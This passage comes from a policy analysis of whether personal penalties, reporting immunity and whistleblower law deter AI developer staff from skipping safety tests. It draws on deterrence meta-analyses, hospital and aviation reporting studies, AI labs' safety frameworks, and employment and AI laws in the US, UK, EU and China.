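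The developer then starts auditing the logs, which raises the expected sanction for skipping the test to $30,000. The manager now runs the test but skips the search. The model still goes out on time, and the developer's records show perfect compliance. If the test would have caught a dangerous flaw in one release out of 100, and the search in one out of 50, the audit has doubled the risk from the manager's shortcut.

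Reducing the gain from an early release makes every shortcut less attractive, whereas raising the penalty for one shortcut leaves the others just as attractive. If the developer keeps the audit and holds back most of the launch bonus, so that the manager gains only $5,000 by releasing on time, neither shortcut is worthwhile. The clawback evidence supports this approach, since companies under less pressure to meet short-term targets showed little displacement.

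The developer could also make the search easier to check, for example by having a second team repeat part of it on a few randomly chosen releases. This would be expensive, and two good teams may find different flaws, so a missed flaw would be weak evidence of carelessness. But in the example, the audit would only need to raise the expected sanction from $8,000 to above $20,000, which it could do without catching every shortened search.

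A developer still has reason to act on skipped tests despite displacement. Almost half of the adopters in Chan and colleagues' study did not switch to manipulating the business, and honest accounts are valuable in themselves. But the number of skipped tests can't be the developer's only measure of whether punishment works, because it is the number staff have most reason to reduce by other means.

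### Pooling the studies

A single natural experiment can be unusual, so a review of many studies is a useful check. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 eligible studies of how legal and regulatory action affects offending by companies and their staff. The studies covered offences such as pollution, price-fixing and safety violations, and their data ranged from regulators' records to surveys that asked people what they would do in an imagined situation.

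The reviewers grouped the results by type of action and by whether a study measured individuals or companies. The table shows the reviewers' average correlations from studies that compared different people or companies at one time. A positive number means more enforcement was associated with less offending.

| Type of action | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions, such as fines | 0.03 (11 results) | 0.08 (10 results) |
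| Regulatory policy, including inspections | 0.10* (2 results) | −0.06 (18 results) |
| Several types of action together | 0.10* (5 results) | 0.11* (6 results) |

\* Statistically significant

A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending, so even the significant effects are small. Punitive sanctions had no clear effect on individuals or companies. New or stricter laws had a tiny, borderline significant effect on companies, and there were too few results to calculate the effect on individuals.

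The findings on regulatory policy conflict. The reviewers found a large deterrent effect when they pooled eight results that came from comparing groups of companies rather than from correlations. Regulatory policy here also includes agencies' budgets and deregulation, so these findings can't isolate the effect of inspections.

Only four of the review's 25 averages were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Older studies and those without an experiment tended to show more deterrence, which suggests that weak methods exaggerated some effects. Other weaknesses could hide a real effect. For example, regulators inspect and fine the worst offenders most, so punished companies may have worse records than others even if punishment improves them.

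Simpson and colleagues stopped searching for studies in summer 2012, before most of the studies of bankers, Nevada and clawbacks appeared. Much of the same team published a newer analysis of 80 results from 58 studies in *What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). In that analysis, regulatory policy was the only action that significantly deterred companies when used alone, and its effect was inconsistent.

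Schell-Busey and colleagues compare their recommendations with responsive regulation, an approach associated with the criminologist John Braithwaite in which regulators start with persuasion and move to heavier penalties if it fails. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised the team's diligence but thought the available studies were too limited for most of its tests.

The pooled results make it unlikely that fines alone have a large and reliable effect on corporate offending. They are much weaker evidence about penalties that an employer imposes on its own staff, because the review covered only government action. Combining several types of action has a modest but more consistent effect, and an AI developer would probably do better to combine audits, coaching and penalties than to rely on dismissals.

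### How far the results apply to engineers

The studies of bankers, Nevada and clawbacks mostly concern senior managers, who can cut a research budget to protect a bonus. An engineer can't do that, but may be the only person who knows how carefully they did a test, which makes some kinds of displacement easier.

These studies also measure money, which companies record in their accounts. Nobody routinely repeats an AI developer's safety tests after a release, so researchers would have little to compare before and after a change in personal liability.

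Nevada's law limits what managers owe the company and its shareholders. A person harmed by an AI model is usually not a shareholder, and shareholders may not object to a skipped test if skipping it made them money. Strengthening this kind of liability would therefore do more to prevent breaches that damage the company than breaches that mainly endanger the public.

None of these natural experiments changed the rules on appeals, either. The marriage laws and clawbacks changed how much a manager could lose, and Nevada changed what a claimant had to prove. The experiments support the view that shielding people from the cost of a penalty weakens deterrence, but they can't show whether a hearing that sometimes overturns a penalty also weakens it.

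Britain's regime for senior managers could provide a closer comparison, because it covered banks before most other financial firms. Researchers could test whether failures such as TSB's became rarer at banks while other firms were still outside the regime. Banks were also adapting to other reforms after the financial crisis, so researchers would need to compare them with firms that faced similar changes.

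An AI developer could run a cleaner test by introducing a safety clawback for half of its release teams, chosen at random, and extending it to the rest a year later. During that year, an outside laboratory would retest models from both groups without knowing which group each came from. If the teams with the clawback recorded fewer skipped tests but the laboratory found just as many flaws in their models as in the other teams' models, the clawback would have improved the records without making the models safer.

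## Surveys and incident reports on whether punishment silences staff

The main objection to personal sanctions is that staff may not report a breach if they expect a colleague to lose their job over it, and some breaches come to light only through reports.

A heavier penalty can fail to increase deterrence if it makes staff report less. Suppose that audits catch 5% of shortcuts and colleagues report another 15%, so the developer learns of 20%. It then doubles the penalty from $100,000 to $200,000, and colleagues, who think this is too harsh, report only 5%. The developer now learns of 10%, half as many as before, and the expected penalty per shortcut is still $20,000, so deterrence has not increased.

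### What office staff say about security rules

Employers' information security policies cover things like sharing passwords, copying files and updating software. Office staff can quietly break these policies to save time, as they could a safety policy at an AI developer. Researchers have surveyed employees about how likely and how severe they think punishment would be, and about whether they follow the rules.

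Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, in *Seeing the forest and the trees* (2017), pooled 25 of these studies. Another team pooled 35 studies from 2003 to 2018, with more than 10,000 responses, but looked only at sanctions. The table shows how strongly each belief went with compliance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| What the employee believes | Pool of 25 studies | Pool of 35 studies |
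|---|---|---|
| Following the policy is a good thing (attitude) | 0.57 | – |
| Breaking it would be wrong (personal norms) | 0.54 | – |
| Managers and colleagues expect compliance (social norms) | 0.54 | – |
| The company would detect a breach | 0.41 | 0.33 (detection and punishment together) |
| The company would punish a breach | 0.33 | |
| The punishment would be heavy | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| The punishment would come quickly | – | 0.22 |

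Certainty of detection mattered more than severity of punishment in both pools, though only slightly in the larger one. Attitudes and norms mattered most, but Cram and colleagues point out that they are also the hardest for managers to change.

The two pools give different results for severity, partly because its correlation with compliance varies with the rule and the offence. In the smaller pool, severity had a correlation of 0.29 with following security policy in general, but only 0.04 with following a specific rule, such as keeping anti-virus software up to date. In the larger pool, the correlation was 0.40 in studies of at least partly malicious acts, such as pirating software, and 0.24 in studies of other breaches. The threat of dismissal may therefore do more to stop an engineer from stealing a model's weights than from skipping a test.

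These figures probably overstate how much attitudes matter. Of the 25 studies, 21 measured what employees intended to do, and the other measure was what employees said they did. Someone who wants to look responsible will say that the policy is sensible and that they intend to follow it, which creates a correlation even if they ignore the policy at work. An employee who has been faking records is also unlikely to admit it in a questionnaire. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) want researchers in this field to examine the assumptions behind deterrence theory. One assumption is that employees know what the penalties are, but many people have never read their employer's security policy.

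The surveys also measure whether people obey rules, not whether they speak up about violations. Better evidence on speaking up comes from hospitals and aviation.

### Hospital units that reported more errors

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes a 1996 paper by Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson on drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators checked patients' charts, visited the units and collected confidential reports, and they found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson had expected well-led units to make fewer errors, but the rate was higher in units whose staff thought well of their nurse manager, with a correlation of 0.74.

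Edmondson concluded that staff in the well-led units were probably more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes another nurse who was made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

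The best evidence comes from separating the errors by how the investigators found them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with how well the manager coached staff. For errors that also showed up in patients' charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. If good managers had caused more mistakes, the charts should have shown more mistakes too.

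The study is small, and it mostly measured how managers treated people, not whether they disciplined them. Staff also rated the statement "If you make a mistake in this unit it is held against you". Units where fewer people agreed reported more errors, but the correlation was only 0.44, and with eight units it would have to reach about 0.74 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. In a study of nine hospitals, researchers watched 26 nurses at work and saw something go wrong, such as a missing drug or broken equipment, about once an hour per nurse. In 93% of cases the nurse found a quick fix and told nobody who could prevent the problem from happening again. Nobody would have punished them for most of these problems, but the nurses were busy and thought that coping alone was part of the job. An AI developer that promised never to punish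 anybody might still hear little from engineers who work around a broken testing tool every day.

Consistent enforcement may even encourage reporting. In 2010 Tahira Probst and Armando Estrada published a survey of 425 workers in five industries with a high risk of injury. The workers left about two and a half accidents unreported for every one they reported. Under-reporting was worse where the organization cared less about safety and where supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently. Workers may have kept quiet because they couldn't predict how a supervisor would react, or because nobody seemed to care. The survey can't separate these explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that enforcement always discourages reporting.

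### Immunity for American pilots

Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes a scheme for reporting near misses that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA promised immunity in exchange for reports but withdrew it after about a year. Reports then fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the scheme.

The FAA tried again in 1975, after an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia and killed 92 people. Pilots and controllers were reluctant to report to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, began to receive the reports and remove the names. Reports rose about tenfold. Eisenbraun treats this as support for immunity, but the FAA seems to have offered to waive discipline from the start, so the rise may owe more to NASA receiving the reports instead of the FAA.

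In the early years, one report protected everybody involved in an incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending this "blanket immunity". Bond said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had been unable to pursue another 116, about a quarter of the total. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

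Critics replied that the FAA itself was to blame for most of the blocked cases. Congressman John Burton found that about 28% of them had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed, and he blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%. NASA's staff checked about 3,300 of the FAA's enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175.

The two sides compromised. The immunity now covers only the person who files the report, and the FAA can still find that the person broke a rule. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

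- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unfit for the job;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the past five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

NASA warns that it passes on reports of accidents and crimes with names attached. Similar terms at an AI developer would protect an engineer who tested the wrong version of a model and reported it within ten days, but not one who faked the result. The finding would stay on the engineer's record, unlike the violations that Chicago's police settlements removed, so the developer could treat a second breach more seriously.

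The narrower immunity was still enough to keep people reporting. By the late 2010s the reporting system was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year, compared with about 5,000 in the late 1970s. Flying had grown and airlines had begun forwarding reports from their own systems, so the comparison doesn't show that limited immunity works as well as broad immunity.

### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark's experience shows that disclosing incident reports can silence people even if nobody disciplines them. In 1997, freedom of information law forced the Danish aviation regulator to disclose the contents of its incident reports. It received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors.

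In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law that made flight safety reports confidential and gave immunity to the people who filed them. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that air traffic controllers, pilots and others must report within 72 hours. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. An employer can still retrain someone or take them off duty, as long as the purpose isn't to punish them.

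Reports from flight crews rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002. Roughly a quarter concerned air traffic control, which had previously reported very little. The total stayed at around 3,700 a year until at least early 2007.

The law also made it an offence not to report, so immunity can't explain the whole increase. The immunity and the duty to report probably reinforced each other. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting it too, so a controller who expects the pilot to report has a strong reason to report quickly. Under the same rules, an engineer at an AI developer who skipped a test would have the same reason to report it if a colleague had noticed.

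The Danish reports also seem to have made flying safer. They revealed many cases in which private pilots had strayed onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout. The regulator ran a campaign about the problem in late 2002. Recorded cases rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, and then fell every year to 9 in 2006. Since pilots and controllers were still sending in plenty of other reports, private pilots probably did stray onto runways less often.

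Legal protection does not lead everyone to report safety problems. In a survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, where the law now supports such reporting, 84% trusted their airline to treat reports fairly, but 33% admitted to not reporting something or leaving out information. In an earlier survey in Australia, 57% trusted their airline and 53% admitted to under-reporting. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the gap.

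### Just culture and who draws the line

Aviation's compromise between immunity and punishment is called "just culture," which reserves discipline for reckless conduct. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, popularized a version in which managers also console people after honest errors and coach them out of risky habits.

An engineer who always skips the last hour of a long test because nothing ever goes wrong in it would get coaching, while one who knows that a model has dangerous abilities and hides the result would be fired. A common check is whether a similarly qualified colleague would have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual will probably achieve little.

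Like process accountability, Marx's scheme bases the response on the choice a person made, not the harm that followed. This makes discipline depend less on luck, because two engineers who took the same risk get the same response.

A manager usually decides whether a risky habit has become recklessness. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, has argued that who draws this line matters more than where they draw it. A manager who set an impossible deadline has an interest in calling the engineer reckless, because the alternative is to blame the deadline. Managers and staff may also disagree about what kind of culture they have. In July 2007 *AeroSafety World*, the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, quoted a senior FAA official who said the agency had a "very strong safety culture" and a controllers' union representative who said its air traffic branch practised "a blame and punishment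 culture".

Hudson's *Drawing the Line* lists several reasons why people in aviation may not report. They may fear looking unprofessional, bringing news their superiors don't want to hear, or being prosecuted for something they admitted voluntarily. An engineer deciding whether to admit a violation has to guess how a manager will classify it. If the engineer can't be sure and the worst category means dismissal, a cautious one will keep quiet, even if most managers would only have offered coaching.

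Procedural protections could help with this. Suppose a developer learns of 10% of breaches and every penalty stands. It then lets staff appeal to a neutral panel, which cancels a quarter of the penalties. If reporting did not change, the expected sanction would fall by a quarter. But if staff trust the process enough that the developer now learns of 15% of breaches, the expected sanction rises by an eighth. These figures are hypothetical, and the police arbitration studies could not test for this effect because they began with cases that a department already knew about.

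### Blameless reviews in software

After a failure, many software companies hold blameless reviews, often called blameless postmortems. John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy described the idea in an influential 2012 article. Engineers give a detailed account of what they did, what they knew and what they expected, without fear of punishment. The team then looks for changes to the system that would stop the next person from making the same mistake.

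In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted a live database while trying to fix a problem late at night. The company lost about six hours of its customers' data. It published its notes as it worked on the recovery, referring to the engineer only as a team member. The notes showed that none of GitLab's five backup methods had been working properly, a problem that dismissing the engineer would not have fixed.

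GitLab's case was easy, though, because the engineer had made an honest mistake in a live database and had nothing to hide. The website went down, so everybody knew that something had failed. A skipped safety test may leave the product working perfectly, so no failure triggers a review, and the developer first has to find out that the test was skipped.

Blameless reviews are also a poor response to deliberate falsification. If an engineer fakes a test result and faces only a friendly discussion, colleagues tempted by a launch bonus have little reason not to do the same. Most companies would presumably stop treating the review as blameless once they found evidence of a lie. That again raises the problem of who decides when that happens, and an engineer who has seen one review turn into a disciplinary hearing may be less open in the next.

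### The missing disks at Los Alamos

In July 2004, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, could not account for two computer disks that were supposed to hold classified information. The same month, a laser injured the eye of a 20-year-old student intern. The laboratory's director, Pete Nanos, stopped almost all work. ISHN's *Los Alamos safety culture lacks accountability* (2004) reported that the laboratory had placed 19 people on paid leave, four over safety and 15 over security.

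Some officials thought that the laboratory had been too lenient for years. One told reporters that people who did something wrong had moved to another job there and "didn't get fired". In September the laboratory dismissed four people, and a fifth resigned.

In January 2005 the US Department of Energy announced that the two disks had never existed. Staff had created barcodes for disks that nobody made, and the inventory had counted the disks as missing. The laboratory had suspended people and shut down some of its research for months, partly because of this error.

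The suspensions weren't all mistaken, since the intern's injury was real and a nuclear weapons laboratory should know how many classified disks it has. But the case shows how easily an organization under pressure can treat a gap in its records as proof of misconduct. At an AI developer, a test that looks skipped might be a placeholder for one the team later cancelled.

The episode angered many of the staff, who criticized Nanos on an anonymous blog that a colleague had set up. Nanos left in May 2005. People who write anonymously to the public are still speaking up, but they may no longer trust their managers with the same information. Anyone at Los Alamos who later noticed an inventory discrepancy also knew that reporting it could harm their colleagues.

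### Signs from AI developers

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies for an anonymous way to report concerns and a promise not to retaliate. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

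Current employees, who had the most to lose, were more likely than former ones to withhold their names. Four of the five current employees were anonymous, compared with two of the eight former ones. The four anonymous current employees all worked at OpenAI. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. He still worked there and led a research team when AIWI wrote its account.

The letter's signatories are a small and unusual sample, since all of them had already decided to speak. The letter also concerned public criticism of a company, which is riskier than telling a manager about a skipped test. The signatories feared retaliation for speaking, whereas an engineer who skipped a test fears punishment for the breach. Whistleblower laws address only the fear of retaliation. Both fears may grow after a prominent dismissal, as critics say happened when OpenAI dismissed three safety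 researchers in October 2026.

A staff survey could ask people whether they would report a colleague's shortcut, but, as with the security surveys, people may not do what they say. Edmondson's comparison of voluntary reports with patients' charts suggests a better measure. A developer could have an outside laboratory look for shortcuts in a random sample of its tests and check how many of those shortcuts staff had already reported.

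Suppose the laboratory finds 20 shortcuts in one quarter, 10 of which staff had reported. The developer then dismisses somebody for a shortcut, and the next quarter the laboratory finds 12, 3 of which staff had reported. Shortcuts have fallen by 40%, so the dismissal may have deterred people, but the share that staff report has halved. A developer that counted only staff reports would see a 70% fall and conclude that punishment had almost solved the problem.

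## What contracts, company policies and laws say about AI staff

The developer's safety policy, the employment contract and the law set out some of what might happen after an engineer skips a safety test or reports a colleague for skipping one. In the United States, they leave the employer almost free to punish the engineer, while the new AI laws penalize only the company.

### What the safety frameworks threaten

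Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 20% on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive in charge of risk, and three others mentioned a similar role. Seven developers scored zero on involving internal auditors.

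The table compares the 2025 versions of six frameworks. Developers often revise these documents, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments without clear justification.

| Developer | Who decides | Who can report non-compliance | Stated consequence for a person who breaches the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Staff, anonymously | None specified, only "corrective action" |
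| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by a safety group and overseen by a board committee | Any employee | None specified, only "corrective action" |
| Google DeepMind | Google's internal safety and compliance councils | Not covered | None |
| Meta | A leadership team | Not covered | None |
| Microsoft | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Any employee, anonymously if they wish | None |
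| xAI | Not clearly specified, though it plans to appoint "risk owners" | Staff can take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if an investigation confirmed a report. That could mean dismissing an engineer, retraining a team or repairing a testing tool. Developers may set out penalties in internal handbooks, but outsiders can't check whether they apply them equally to managers and engineers.

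xAI's risk owners slightly resemble Britain's senior managers, who each have a written list of responsibilities. The difference is that no regulator approves a risk owner or can fine one for failing to take reasonable steps.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) made the wording of these frameworks more important by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the internal practices that ensure staff follow it. A developer could list its penalties for skipping a test or faking a record there, and would then have to impose them, because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. That obligation would give staff good reason to take the penalties seriously, but it would give the company's lawyers just as much reason to leave them out.

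Vague wording can also protect staff who break the rules. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. It replied that the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" but denied breaking the law. If OpenAI had later wanted to punish a manager for approving the release, the manager could have made the same argument.

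### What an engineer can lose

Most American AI staff work at will, so a developer can dismiss an engineer without proving anything. The engineer also loses any unvested shares, which the company has promised but not yet handed over. For example, an engineer granted $2 million in shares that vest in equal parts over four years would lose $1.5 million if dismissed after one year.

That is a much larger penalty than the $400,000 in the earlier examples. If investigators uphold 60% of the cases they look into, the expected loss from a $1.5 million penalty exceeds a $20,000 gain as long as the developer detects more than about 2.2% of skipped tests. With a $400,000 penalty, the developer has to detect more than about 8.3%.

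But California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a dismissed engineer can start at a rival straight away. A rival that badly wants the engineer may also replace some of the lost shares. If it replaces three quarters of them, the engineer loses only $375,000, and the developer again has to detect almost 9% of skipped tests.

California also requires employers to cover losses that employees incur by doing their job or obeying instructions, unless the employee believed the instructions were unlawful. If a manager told an engineer to skip a test and a victim's family later sued the engineer over it, the developer would probably have to cover the cost. An engineer who faked the test record without being told to would have a weaker claim. Ordinary staff in California therefore have some legal right to indemnification, even without negotiating for it as executives do.

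### Agreements that punished speaking out

The clearest personal penalty in any AI developer's contracts was for refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, not for breaching a safety policy. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. According to AIWI, those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested, and this seems to have been a common consequence since 2017.

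Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, refused to sign its exit agreement when he left in 2024. His refusal put at risk shares worth $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth. The news site Vox published the terms that May. OpenAI then told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not. It also dropped the clause from its standard agreements and released former staff from it, except where the company had made the same promise to them. More than 500 people may have signed. Anthropic later said it had been removing similar terms from its own severance agreements.

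OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it seems to have kept people quiet for years. The threatened penalty was large, certain to follow a refusal to sign, and easy to impose, because a company can see at once whether somebody has signed. The penalty for skipping a test could also be large, but it would be neither certain nor easy to impose.

Companies still differ in what they promise. AIWI cites the January 2026 AI Safety Index, a Future of Life Institute scorecard, which gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement terms can't stop staff from raising safety concerns. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection. OpenAI was the only major developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy, though AIWI warns that the policy's ban on retaliation may not be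 legally binding.

### Employment arbitration is not labor arbitration

An engineer who thinks their dismissal was illegal may have to take the case to arbitration. The labor scholar Alexander Colvin studied 3,945 employment arbitration cases that the American Arbitration Association handled between 2003 and 2007. Arbitrators decided 1,213 of them, and the employee won 21.4% of those decisions. Half of the winners received $36,500 or less.

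Police arbitrators, by contrast, reduced or overturned the discipline in 52% of Rushin's cases. The two kinds of arbitrator answer different questions, so the gap does not show that employment arbitrators are harsher. A police department has to prove that it had just cause, whereas an at-will employee has to prove that the employer acted for a reason the law forbids, such as race or retaliation for reporting a crime. Suppose a company dismissed an engineer for skipping a test that the engineer honestly believed was unnecessary, and the whole team knew it had been skipped. A labor arbitrator might well reduce the dismissal to a suspension, but an employment arbitrator would have no grounds to intervene.

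Colvin's figures are old, and most of the claimants earned far less than an AI engineer, who can afford a better lawyer. Many other cases were settled, and some of those settlements probably paid the employee something. Google stopped requiring its employees to use arbitration in 2019, so its American staff can sue in court. They would still have to prove that Google acted for an illegal reason.

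The share of penalties that survive appeal in the expected-sanction formula must therefore be close to 100% for most American AI staff. If developers rarely deter skipped tests, appeals are probably not the reason. However, no neutral party checks whether the engineer really skipped the test. In the earlier example, an accurate appeal strengthened deterrence because most of the penalties it overturned had fallen on innocent people, but at-will engineers have no such appeal.

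### London is different

British law gives staff more protection. An employer needs a fair reason for dismissal, such as misconduct, and has to investigate reasonably before acting. An employment tribunal then asks whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed the person. It doesn't decide the right penalty for itself, as American labor arbitrators often do, and it rarely orders the employer to take the person back. If the employee was partly to blame, it can reduce the compensation.

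Staff have generally needed two years of service to bring an unfair dismissal claim. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts this to six months from January 2027. It also removes the limit on compensation for lost earnings, which was a year's pay or roughly £120,000, whichever was lower. The limit mattered most to highly paid staff. Under it, a Google DeepMind engineer in London earning £400,000 a year could recover at most about £120,000 for unfair dismissal, however long it took to find another job.

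The reform makes a careless dismissal more expensive for the company, but it does little for someone who faked a test, because the employer can show a fair reason. Of the systems described here, the British one comes closest to offering an appeal that protects innocent people but not guilty ones. However, a company that fears an expensive tribunal may pay a guilty engineer to leave quietly, and colleagues would then learn nothing from the case.

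In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, mainly over the company's military contracts. Google would have to negotiate with the union only if it recognized the union voluntarily or if a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, ordered it to recognize the union. Even recognition would not automatically bring American-style arbitration. British workers can take a union representative to a disciplinary hearing whether or not their employer recognizes the union.

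### Fines that stop at the company

The main American and European AI laws punish the developer:

| Law | Maximum penalty for the company | Penalty for an individual employee |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB-53 | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
| EU AI Act (developers of general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
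| China's Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan or 5% of yearly turnover | Up to 1 million yuan, and a temporary ban from senior posts |

Lawmakers cut the American penalties before the laws took effect. A California State Assembly analysis lists a cut in SB-53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its two maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the fines.

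New York's RAISE Act comes into force on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a large developer to give the state the names of three contacts. They must answer the regulator's enquiries, but the law attaches no penalty to the role. It also preserves the developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for a harm, and "person" includes an individual. A developer sued over a disaster could therefore try to blame an engineer, although the state can't fine that engineer. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

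For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, or 600 times California's. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to define who is responsible for managing the gravest risks at every level of the organization. This fills a gap that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks, but a person who neglects those responsibilities is still accountable only to the employer.

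Several Chinese laws on data and cybersecurity also set separate penalties for the manager in charge and other directly responsible staff. China's 2023 rules on generative AI rely on those laws for penalties. In 2022 the Chinese internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan over its handling of data, and fined its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan (then about $150,000) each.

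The Didi fines were for breaking data rules, not for skipping a safety test, and $150,000 is a small sum to the founder of a company that size. The ban from senior posts is probably the stronger threat, since an employer can't reimburse it.

### Who may speak up

SB-53 protects "covered employees" who report problems, meaning staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on a product team who sees a colleague fake a test might not qualify. Amendments also removed contractors from the definition, according to the Assembly's analysis. Staff outside the definition can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts.

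SB-53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not those who go to a journalist. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) mainly criticizes the law's threshold, which covers only dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That threshold applies to reports about danger, but the law also protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the developer has violated it, including by breaking the developer's own framework. A tester who reports that a required test never ran may therefore be protected even if the model turns out to be harmless.

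Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. This could make violations more likely to be detected if staff trust the channel. The hospital and aviation evidence suggests they will trust it only if they have seen people treated fairly after a report.

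If the employee sues for retaliation, they first have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, to the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. This helps honest reporters, but it could also protect someone who broke the rules. Suppose an engineer fakes a test record on Monday, reports a manager's unrelated breach on Tuesday and loses their job on Wednesday. The developer would need strong evidence that the faked record alone would have led to dismissal. It could easily provide that if it had dismissed everyone else who faked a record, but it might lose if it had let others off with a warning.

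The protection also doesn't provide immunity. A tester who admits skipping a test has no promise that the developer will overlook it, unlike an American pilot who reports an accidental violation to NASA within ten days.

New York's final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections and outside audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. In the EU, a general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees.

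From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports from covered employees. This would be the first regular official count of safety complaints from inside AI developers, though it will leave out complaints that never reached the state.

### Bills before Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal. They argue that if an OpenAI employee had warned the government before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it is unclear whether current law would have protected the employee, because the danger was not yet illegal.

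In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the yearly defense bill. Both versions would stop employers from forcing these disputes into arbitration, which SB-53 does not mention. According to AIWI, Grassley's bill would also award double back pay.

Other bills concern the developers themselves. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that were before Congress in early December 2026:

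- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside developers and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release of an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards.

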